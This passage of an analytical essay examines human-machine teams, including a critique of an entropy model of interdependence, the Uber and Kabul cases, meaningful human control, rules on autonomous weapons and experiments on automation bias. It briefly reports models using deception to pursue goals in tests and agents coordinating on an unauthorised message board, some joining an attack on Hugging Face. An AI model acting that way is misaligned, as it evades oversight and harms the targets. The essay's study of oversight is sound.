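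But at 5.6 seconds the system had detected an object without identifying it as a person. A car that sounded an alert for every such object would do so constantly, and its operator would soon learn to ignore the alerts. An alert triggered by repeated changes in an object's classification would have sounded less often. If it had sounded at 3.8 seconds, when the car was 76 metres away, the operator could still have stopped in time.

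However, Lawless's description of the operator and the car as "independent" is misleading. The operator depended heavily on the car, and her attention lapsed because it had seemed to manage without her. The two lacked two-way communication.

The NTSB also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and an inadequate safety culture, and for removing redundant safety systems. The last criticism challenges Lawless's claim that redundancy weakens teams. By redundancy he means superfluous members who get in the way of people with distinct roles. But a second automatic brake is useful because it does the same job as the first and may still work when the first fails.

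### The entropy model

Lawless wants a mathematical theory of why some teams work, and he builds it on entropy. In information theory, entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a system has several possible states with probabilities p, its entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit. In thermodynamics, entropy is related to energy that can no longer do useful work. Lawless uses the word in both senses.

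Joint entropy is the uncertainty about two agents taken together. Suppose a car and its driver can each brake or continue, with equal probability. If their choices are independent, there are four equally likely combinations and the joint entropy is 2 bits. If the driver always does what the car does, only two combinations remain and the joint entropy falls to 1 bit. The table adds two cases that matter for Lawless's theory.

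| Case | First agent | Second agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| One choice fixes the other | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both always brake | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Entangled quantum pair | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Lawless starts with independent agents, whose joint entropy is the sum of their separate entropies, S(A,B) = S(A) + S(B). Agents that depend on each other have fewer possible combinations, so S(A,B) ≤ S(A) + S(B). He connects this with the saying that a whole is greater than the sum of its parts, because the whole produces less entropy than the parts would separately. In the limit, a perfect team acts as a single unit with one degree of freedom. The logarithm of one is zero, so the team's structure produces no entropy.

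He then turns from uncertainty to energy. Structural entropy production (SEP) is the energy a team uses to hold itself together, for example when members quarrel, roles are badly assigned or a new member arrives. Maximum entropy production (MEP) is the most the team can produce when it directs its available energy at the task. Lawless, Moskowitz and Doctor (2023), in *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams*, compare a good team to the most powerful hurricane, which has the tightest structure around the smallest eye.

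The final step is a trade-off, which Lawless writes as

ΔSEP × ΔMEP ≈ C,

where Δ means uncertainty and C is a constant. The model is a familiar relation in signal processing, where a short pulse has a wide spread of frequencies and a long pulse has a narrow one. Lawless takes the equation to mean that a team with a well-fitting structure can devote more of its energy to its work.

The underlying idea is sensible. If a team with 40 working hours cuts coordination from 10 hours to 5, the time left for its task rises from 30 hours to 35. But the two amounts here add up to a constant. If their product were constant instead, halving coordination time would double task time to 60 hours, which is more than the team has.

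The equation also refers to uncertainties rather than amounts. A team that always wastes exactly half its energy on quarrels has no uncertainty about its structural costs, but it is still a bad team. Lawless and colleagues describe the best teams as those in which uncertainty about structural costs approaches zero and uncertainty about output approaches infinity. Taken literally, that would make the best team's output completely unpredictable.

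Lawless represents teams in conflict by reversing the earlier inequality, so that the whole produces more entropy than the sum of its parts. In information theory, joint entropy can never exceed that sum. The reversal makes sense if S now stands for wasted energy, since people who quarrel may waste more together than apart. But then the reasoning about bits and degrees of freedom no longer applies.

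### Is "quantum-like" needed?

Physicists can describe the entangled pair completely, but the state of either particle alone is as uncertain as it can be. Erwin Schrödinger, whom Lawless often quotes, observed that the best possible knowledge of a whole need not include the best possible knowledge of its parts. Lawless sees the same pattern in the National Academies' conclusion that nobody can break a team's performance down into individual contributions. Lawless and colleagues say they are borrowing from quantum mechanics rather than building a quantum-mechanical model. This leaves open whether the borrowing explains anything that ordinary probability cannot.

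A team would need a quantum explanation if its joint entropy were lower than that of one of its members. This is impossible outside quantum physics, because someone who is uncertain what the driver will do must be at least as uncertain what the driver and the car will do together. Lawless's perfect team has zero joint entropy, so it seems to need a quantum explanation if its members still have open choices.

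Ordinary teams can reach zero uncertainty in another way. Suppose a hazard appears half the time, and the car and driver both brake exactly when it does. An observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about what the pair will do until they see the road, and then none, because whether there is a hazard determines both actions. The team has a reliable structure and flexible behaviour, and ordinary conditional probability describes it completely.

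Indivisible contributions don't require quantum theory either. Two drivers who meet head-on in a lane pass safely if both steer to their own left or both to their own right. If each chooses at random, you can't tell from one driver's choice whether they passed safely. The outcome depends only on the combination of their choices, so nobody can divide the credit between them.

In their 2025 paper, Lawless and Moskowitz add that a tensor product cannot represent interdependence. In quantum theory, a pair whose state can be written as such a product is not entangled. But the corresponding rule in ordinary probability, that separate chances multiply, already fails for the driver who copies the car. The driver and the car each brake half the time, so multiplying gives a one-in-four chance that both brake, when the real chance is one in two. Lawless and Moskowitz extend their point to the tensors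 inside language models. In machine learning, however, a tensor is an array of numbers, which can represent dependent choices as easily as independent ones.

The quantum comparison would be useful if it predicted something that ordinary models get wrong. One candidate is how the order of questions affects people's answers, which some psychologists model with quantum probability. Lawless and colleagues mention such effects but use their equation to derive the trade-off between structure and performance. Quantum uncertainty relations set a minimum for the product of two uncertainties but do not keep it constant. The proposal that people and machines should warn and sometimes stop each other does not depend on the quantum language.

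### The evidence from oil firms and fighter pilots

In his best-known comparison, Lawless reports that in 2017 Exxon produced about as much oil as China's Sinopec with about one-eighth as many employees. *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems* gives the same comparison for 2018. In a wider study of leading oil firms, he found fewer redundant workers in companies from freer countries. He concludes that redundancy reduces interdependence and so harms performance.

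This correlation has many possible explanations. A company that runs its own filling stations and drilling crews employs more people than one that leaves these to contractors. A state-owned company may keep people employed because its government wants it to. Lawless also infers interdependence from the number of employees and does not observe how they work together. People on a small staff might hardly depend on one another.

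He found a similar pattern in armed forces, which were smaller in freer countries, and also found that redundancy was associated with corruption. But the size of an army also depends on conscription, the threats a country faces and whether it can afford equipment that replaces soldiers. The finding about army size is weak evidence of how well an army fights.

In 2020 Lawless reported that a statistical model of how that March's fall in oil prices affected five companies accounted for nearly all the variation (an R-square of 0.9695). He compared each company's fall in share price over the year to date with its fall on a single day, adjusting for revenue per employee. Five companies are too few for a general claim, and all five were American, so comparing them cannot test a theory about freedom. If the year-to-date figure included the day of the shock, the two falls would also tend to go together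 regardless of staffing.

His study of the Middle East and North Africa is somewhat larger, with 15 countries. Countries that scored higher on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which he uses as a measure of education, also ranked higher for patents, with a correlation of 0.81. But the index also includes income and life expectancy, and richer countries can pay for more research. Lawless expected countries with larger populations to rank lower because he assumed they had more free riders, but the correlation was weak, at 0.28, and not statistically significant.

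A study of US Air Force pilots had a clearer outcome. Air combat training predicted who won mock dogfights, while classroom knowledge did not. But the pilots flew single-seat jets, and the study compared individual preparation rather than teamwork. Lawless explains the contrast with the patent results by saying that mental and physical skills are "orthogonal", or unrelated. That may be true, but he also expects people in orthogonal roles to give uncorrelated reports, even when they depend closely on each other. Correlations cannot test interdependence if both their presence and their absence can support it.

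The most relevant evidence on teamwork comes from J. Cummings, who studied 500 scientific teams in the US National Science Foundation's database. Lawless reports that the best were fully interdependent and the worst were interdisciplinary. Lawless and colleagues call the finding on interdependence anecdotal. It also concerns people who can talk to one another and share a profession, unlike a driver and a car.

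None of these comparisons measured human-machine teams. Besides the Uber crash, Lawless contrasts two carmakers. BMW's mixed teams of people and robots did well in 2017 and 2018, while Tesla's heavily automated factory missed its targets and the company replaced many robots with people. He blames Tesla's trouble on robots that could not report gaps in their vision to their operators. Yet he also says that better robot vision solved the problem, which suggests that the robots needed better sensors at least as much as better communication. In 2022 he still listed metrics for the trade-off between structure and performance as future work. In 2025 Lawless and Moskowitz described the goal of interdependent thought and behaviour in human-machine teams as "not as far along".

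### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans. US forces tracked a white Toyota for eight hours and wrongly concluded that it posed an imminent threat to the airport.

Lawless's *Risk Determination versus Risk Perception* (2022) quotes the findings of Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who interviewed 29 people and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. He recommended better information sharing, an explicit check for civilians, especially children, and a separate "red team" to argue against the main interpretation.

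Lawless describes the failure as the suppression of other views in an emotional rush to judgement, which goes beyond the findings he quotes. Said stressed that the force was under great strain, but he also found that those involved sincerely believed they had identified a threat, so they may have missed an alternative without anyone suppressing it.

The case is good evidence for organised disagreement, but it only weakly supports the entropy model because nobody measured the team's entropy. People interpreted the intelligence and decided to fire, and Lawless wrote that no drone then in use was autonomous, so this is not a case of machine autonomy.

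Said's red team also supports the half of Madison's argument that Lawless neglects. Its members can notice a mistake because they have not spent eight hours forming the same belief as everyone else. A machine could do a similar job if it searched the images for children and could block a strike but never order one. It would need data or methods that did not lead it to the same errors as the team. People would also need to know how often it missed a child, or they might wrongly assume that no children were present whenever it did not object.

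### Claims about AI that have aged badly

Some of the programme's arguments rest on what machines could not do at the time. Lawless wrote in 2020 that machines were "not yet autonomous", and he later said the same of all robots and drones then in use in *Risk Determination versus Risk Perception*. If autonomy includes driving passengers with nobody at the wheel, the later statement was already out of date, because Waymo had opened such a service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

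*Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems* reported in 2022 that champion debaters still beat AI. In June 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions. A machine would therefore be a stronger rival in Lawless's adversarial teams, but not necessarily a more reliable one, because an argument can persuade an audience without being true.

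Lawless and colleagues also quoted the National Academies' view that AI could not learn to generalise to new situations. That claim now needs qualifying. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve, the best AI score was about 0.5% in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under the standard conditions (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). The score doesn't show that such a system would cope with a pedestrian at night, or that it could explain its reasons accurately to its operator.

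Lawless and Moskowitz claimed that robots cannot yet manage other robots, but they were writing about warehouse machines, so progress in software does not refute them. Lawless and colleagues also claimed, drawing on research on the board game Stratego, that AI could not handle large real-world problems involving many agents and incomplete information. That claim is now out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a counterexample in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* During a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents' close cooperation served the attack. Interdependence protects people only when some member of the team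 has both a reason to object and the power to stop the others.

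## The case for reserving certain decisions to people

Many scholars, governments and campaigners hold that people must keep some decisions even if machines would decide better. This view differs from distrust of today's machines. If autonomous weapons came to mistake farmers for fighters less often than soldiers do, anyone who opposed them only because of those mistakes should drop the objection, but anyone who thinks a person must decide whether to kill would still have reason to object.

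The position has three grounds: somebody must answer for a decision, people deserve to have a human decide their fate, and society must keep the power to correct mistakes. Each applies to a different range of decisions.

### Responsibility

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its makers and users may have too little control over it for anyone to blame them fairly, and blaming the machine achieves nothing. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, argue that human-machine teams raise a further difficulty. Because information passes both ways between person and machine, an investigator may be unable to tell which of them made a decision. In one of their hypothetical cases, a pilot attacks a convoy carrying refugees because sensor drones have assessed the vehicles as legitimate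 military targets.

Reserving the decision to the pilot gives a court someone to try, but the pilot may be the wrong person. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls this the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew to fly the plane by hand.

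The Uber crash in Tempe fits her description in part. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They later charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Her inattention was a real fault, but so were Uber's decisions about the car's safety systems.

Elish's objection defeats any rule that leaves a person with a decision but without the time or information to make it, but not a rule that provides both. Where nobody can provide them, the law can hold someone else responsible. In 2022 the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland recommended that the organisation behind a driving system should answer for how a car drives while it is driving itself. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, also ties responsibility to control. In March 2026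 it welcomed a draft United Nations text stating that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but added that responsibility means little unless people really control the weapons.

Accountability does not always require a person to make the decision. A manufacturer can agree to pay for whatever harm its machine does, much as employers pay for their employees' negligence. Compensation may be enough for a dented car, but in the case of an unlawful killing, a court also needs to establish what somebody knew and intended.

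### Dignity

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has for years urged states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, gave a reason for this in 2013. A weapon that matches sensor readings to a profile removes the moment before a killing when a person can recognise the target as a human being and hold fire.

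Critics answer that an artillery shell does not deliberate either, and that soldiers sometimes kill out of hatred. The gunner deliberates before firing, but usually about a position on a map and not about each person there. The dignity argument therefore either rules out much of ordinary warfare or requires only that someone think about the particular attack. Under the weaker requirement, a commander may release an autonomous weapon against a tank column she has identified, but may not send one out for a week to look for people who fit a description.

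Better performance does not answer this argument. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) discuss Riesen's moral case for fully autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. They object that Riesen does not say whose laws he means or how anyone would validate the weapons' reliability. Validation is a serious practical problem, but even a weapon that passed every test would kill people whose deaths no person had considered.

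The dignity argument also applies outside war, for instance when a court sends someone to prison or takes a child from its parents. It applies less clearly to medicine, because a patient who prefers the more accurate machine is also making a choice that deserves respect. In medicine, then, dignity supports a right to ask for a human doctor more than a duty to use one.

### Keeping the power to correct mistakes

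*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. Officers discovered the error by comparing the warning with other systems. They could do so because the decision to retaliate had stayed with people who had another source of information.

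This argument depends on consequences, so any extra errors people make also matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that people get 3% of some kind of decision wrong and a machine gets 1% wrong. Over 100,000 decisions a year, reserving them all to people causes 2,000 extra errors. But suppose the machine might also develop a fault that makes half its decisions wrong, and that nobody would notice for a year because nobody still knows how to do the work. The machine would then make 50,000 errors that year instead of 1,000. Reserving the decisions causes fewer errors overall if the yearly chance of such a fault is above about 4% (2,000 ÷ 49,000).

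If people decide a random 5% of the cases, they make only about 100 more errors than the machine would have made, fewer than if they decided the whole class. They also stay in practice and have a standard for judging the machine. The need to correct mistakes is therefore a good reason to preserve human skill and the means to switch a machine off. It justifies reserving a whole class of decisions mainly where a single mistake is irreversible, as in a nuclear launch.

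Both of the 2025 papers against full autonomy rely on this argument, but they set different limits. Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much the AI model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output does not affect what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risk to people grows with each level because users give up more control, and they would rule out the top level. They would still permit agents that carry out multi-step tasks within limits that people set. Many coding agents now write and run programs, so whether they fall under the ban depends on how firmly those limits constrain them.

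Adewumi and colleagues sort systems into three levels. Level 1 systems pursue objectives that people have set, level 2 systems also adapt to changes in their environment, and level 3 systems develop objectives of their own. They want a ban, with no expiry date, on level 3 systems that lack responsible human oversight. They would permit the first two levels in general, and apparently level 3 if responsible people oversee it. But they also think level 2 weapons without such oversight are enough to pose an existential threat. Their position implies that a system's level matters less than what it can do and who oversees it.

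They cite tests of advanced models by Meinke and colleagues (2024) as evidence that agents alter their goals. In most of those tests, the models used deception to pursue a goal the testers had given them. These results are a strong reason to oversee systems well below level 3, but weak evidence that machines already choose their own objectives.

### Tracking and tracing

A demand for human control needs some account of what control is. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people make all moral decisions, although machines may carry out those that people have already made. The chapter defines a moral decision as one that affects human values, which include privacy and safety as well as life. It also rules out any autonomous behaviour by a machine that influences the outcome of such a decision.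 Read literally, this excludes a great deal. For example, van Diggelen and colleagues point out that software that sorts radar contacts into friendly and hostile influences whether someone later fires.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions instead. They adapted the conditions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

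- **Tracking:** the whole system, including its people and procedures, responds to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Having a person approve each action is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet either condition. Meeting both conditions also does not ensure that anyone can stop the machine in time, so effective control is a separate requirement.

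In the military example of the pilot and the sensor drones, the pilot's reason to attack a convoy is that it carries enemy forces, and the presence of refugees is a decisive reason to hold fire. If the drones classify convoys by the number, spacing and heat of the vehicles, they cannot distinguish lorries carrying refugees from lorries carrying soldiers. The team then fails the tracking condition even though a person released the weapon. It would do better if the drones looked for signs of civilians, or if the commander used them only where no civilians were travelling.

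Tracing could fail in the same attack. An engineer may know that nobody tested the drones on civilian convoys but assume that the pilot will check, while the pilot assumes that the engineers tested everything. Each meets only half of the tracing condition, which requires one person both to understand the drones' limits and to accept responsibility for using them. A commander who had read the test results and accepted responsibility for using the drones in that area would meet the condition.

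In an emergency department, a nurse might work with software that proposes the order in which patients see a doctor. The hospital wants patients ranked by medical urgency. If the developers trained the software on how much treatment earlier patients received, patients from groups that used to receive less treatment for the same illness would wait too long. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported a similar fault in *Science*, in an algorithm widely used in American healthcare that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed.

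The nurse can correct some failures of tracking by moving a grey, sweating patient up the list. She can't correct a pattern that shows only across thousands of patients, so tracing should also reach someone, such as a medical director, who knows how the developers trained the software, checks its results for different groups and answers for keeping it in use. The medical team has an advantage over the military one because the nurse can examine a waiting patient again after 15 minutes.

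### When the person cannot act

People can die under a fixed rule that a person must make the decision at the time, because that person may be incapacitated. The rule would forbid the automatic recovery that saves an unconscious fighter pilot. It would also forbid implanted defibrillators, which detect a dangerous heart rhythm and deliver a shock within seconds, often after the patient has passed out.

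Reserving certain decisions to people doesn't require a rule that strict. The patient agreed to the implant, a cardiologist set the heart rates at which it acts, and the patient can ask to have it turned off. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, as opposed to real-time control. Prior control gives people more time to think, but they know less about the situation in which the machine will act. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend deciding as much as possible beforehand and keeping a way to make late changes.

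The more a machine has to interpret, the less its user has decided in advance. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare three naval weapons. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made at launch. An intelligent mine explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classes as a threat has considerable freedom to interpret its orders. The implanted defibrillator resembles the guided torpedo, because its trigger is narrow and doctors understand it well.

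Part of the objection still holds. An armed drone guarding a patrol might lose contact with its wounded operator. Under prior control, it could still shoot down incoming rockets, since nobody is aboard them. But if the rule forbids it to fire at people without a human decision, soldiers it could have defended may die. People who defend the rule on grounds of dignity have to accept such deaths, while those who defend it only on grounds of responsibility could let the drone fire and name an officer who answers for what it does when out of contact.

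### Gillespie's hierarchy of limited powers

Tony Gillespie, an engineer at University College London, proposes a way to assign responsibility when decisions move back and forth between people and machines. Under his proposal, an enquiry should be able to trace every decision and action of the human-machine team to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies it. To make that possible, he arranges the team as a hierarchy, adapting an architecture based on military command.

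One human leader sits at the top. Below the leader come the interface, a manager that distributes the work, the units that run individual tasks, and the people and machines that carry them out. Each unit has an "authorised power", the range of actions it may take without asking the unit above. A unit that receives a task proceeds as follows:

1. It checks that the task is within its authorised power.
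2. It predicts the results of several possible plans and ranks them.
3. It checks whether it has the authority to carry out the best plan, and tries another if it does not.
4. If it may not carry out any of them, it goes into a safe state and informs the unit above.

A learning algorithm can suggest plans, but its suggestions go through the same check. Two units can exchange a task only if the level above authorises the transfer. This gives an investigator a record of who held a decision, who authorised its transfer and what limits applied. In the refugee case, the drones might be allowed to track vehicles but have to send their images to the pilot before labelling a convoy as a target.

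Gillespie also applies the scheme to a robot that cares for an elderly person at home. The person is the team leader, and the healthcare provider that leases the robot to them is responsible for maintaining it. The robot may offer medication but may not force the person to take it, because doing so would legally be assault. The decision to refuse treatment therefore stays with the patient.

The hierarchy limits what a machine may do, but it is less effective at ensuring that the machine does it well. A drone authorised to classify vehicles can still misclassify them. Gillespie accepts that a leader cannot query every decision, so he adds triggers that refer certain critical actions to the leader beforehand. He would also have the interface monitor the leader for signs of overload. If the leader is overloaded, the machine may suggest ways to lighten the load, but it cannot take over the leader's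 work on its own initiative. This protects the leader's authority but does not help if the leader is unconscious. Gillespie mentions temporary substitute chains of command for busy leaders, and an organisation could also authorise one in advance for unconscious leaders.

Gillespie's scheme could reduce the risk of a moral crumple zone, because suppliers would have to state beforehand which decisions are theirs. It could also create one if a supplier wrote the limits so that every difficult case went to the leader. Gillespie requires that the leader have enough time and information, but he admits that it will be hard to measure how long a person needs in a fast-changing system.

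### What the rules require

Two existing sets of rules directly address human control, and states are discussing a third. None currently requires a person to approve everything a machine does.

| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Must a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Law, but its duties do not yet apply | No, except for remote biometric identification |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binds the Department of Defense, which can amend it | No |
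| United Nations talks on autonomous weapons | No instrument agreed | Undecided |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that triage emergency patients. The Act does not apply to military systems. Providers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. These requirements come close to defining effective control, although Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision. Experiments are needed to show whether such review works.

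The Article reserves a decision outright to people in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgement in deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon, so a person need not choose each target. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off the attack or request further instructions.

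Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before deployment. The Directive exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The Directive therefore relies mainly on controlling weapons in advance and on the department's own willingness to enforce that control.

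The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, international humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate civilian harm. But a person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, and the convention has no protocol on this.

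A group of government experts worked for three years on a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and the report included elements of an instrument but left open whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

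The agreed wording hid disagreement about what it requires. A year earlier, delegates were debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). In another United Nations transcript, Turkey states its understanding that the final report's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard, and adds that they do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

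The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

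The month before, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its members can block an agreement. Activists quoted by the Los Angeles Times accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. States could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as many did in the 1990s when they were dissatisfied with its rules on landmines and agreed on a ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way might not bind the states that lead in developing these weapons.

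## What experiments show about human control inside teams

If the argument from speed to irreversibility is right, people will approve machine decisions without examining them closely. Lawless expects interdependent partners to correct each other's mistakes. A rule that reserves a decision for a person achieves little unless that person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. All three positions therefore depend on what a person inside a team can do.

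In most experiments the participant gives the final answer and so can refuse the machine's decision. Effective control also requires understanding. The experiments test this understanding, particularly whether people know when to refuse. They rarely test whether anyone can undo a decision that has already taken effect.

### Better than the person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. To compare results across different tasks, the meta-analysis used Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, combinations scored 0.64 higher than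 people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two partners working alone.

One of the experiments shows how both results can hold. Participants had to decide whether hotel reviews were fake. People alone got 55% right and the AI got 73%, while people who saw the AI's prediction before deciding got 69%. Since a review is either fake or genuine, overruling the AI either corrects a mistake or creates one:

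team accuracy = AI accuracy + mistakes corrected − mistakes created.

For every 100 reviews, participants created an average of four more mistakes than they corrected. That average is the same whether they corrected 10 and created 14 or corrected 1 and created 5.

Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of control. A participant who accepted every prediction unread would have scored 73% and beaten the team, but would have had control in name only. The actual participants did reject predictions, but they did so badly because they could not tell which ones were wrong.

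Teams did better when the human was the stronger partner. In a bird-identification task with the same design, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Across all the experiments, combinations beat both partners when people were better alone (g = 0.46) and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human review will become less reliable as machines improve, even if the reviewers' own skill stays the same.

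The same researchers published a successor in October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered only generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and drew on almost entirely different studies. Brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 74 papers, mostly on older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
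| Combination against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The intervals in the last row overlap, so the loss has not clearly grown. It has not gone away either, though there had been a hint that it might. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the earlier meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

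The newer estimate also has weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. In both meta-analyses, results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of clinical research, reports that even within medicine, studies of advice to clinicians, of simulated team coordination and of oversight do not form a single body of evidence.

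The 2026 results give Lawless some support. Teams that divided the work between person and machine did better, relative to the stronger partner, than teams that did not (p = 0.031). However, the finding is exploratory, and other features of the experiments might explain it. It also concerns distinct roles rather than mutual checking. If a person writes a report's introduction while the machine draws the charts, they have divided the work, but the person is not in a position to correct the charts.

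In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), software chose between a human answer and an AI answer for each item according to how confident each was. This raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, so even choosing perfectly could not have added more than 8.9 points. Whether that is a small gain depends on how much harm the mistakes could do; it is worth employing a person to catch a false warning of a missile attack, for example.

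### Whether people notice the machine's mistakes

Experiments on automation bias focus on cases in which the machine is wrong. In a study that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The results show that expertise reduces the bias without removing it, but they don't give the error rate of a working clinic, because the researchers chose the errors and no patient depended on the answers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a similar result from 2020, in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

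*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave people one, three or five AI advisers for three prediction tasks, on income, reoffending and dating. With three advisers, average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, but five were not significantly better than one. The number of advisers did not systematically change how far people relied on them, though some participants with three reported changing their answer when all three disagreed with them. Changing an answer for that reason is sensible if the advisers make separate mistakes. But three copies of one model may well agree because they share the same fault, and adding them would then be a weak safeguard.

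Overseeing AI agents is harder because an agent produces a finished piece of work rather than a single answer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents whose code contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

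Suppose an agent writes a program that adds up a company's invoices but omits any in a foreign currency. A reviewer who tries it on 20 domestic invoices gets the right total every time and becomes more confident with each test. A manager who counted the tests, or asked the reviewer how sure she was, would wrongly conclude that the review was thorough. So review can be nominal even when the reviewer works hard, and not only in the usual example of a bored operator clicking "approve".

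Summaries add to the difficulty. If the agent reports only that all its tests passed, the report may be true, but the reviewer cannot see from it which test is missing. *Designing for oversight*, a February 2026 study cited in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), investigated how dependence on AI and the abstraction of information affect human supervision in decision-making teams.

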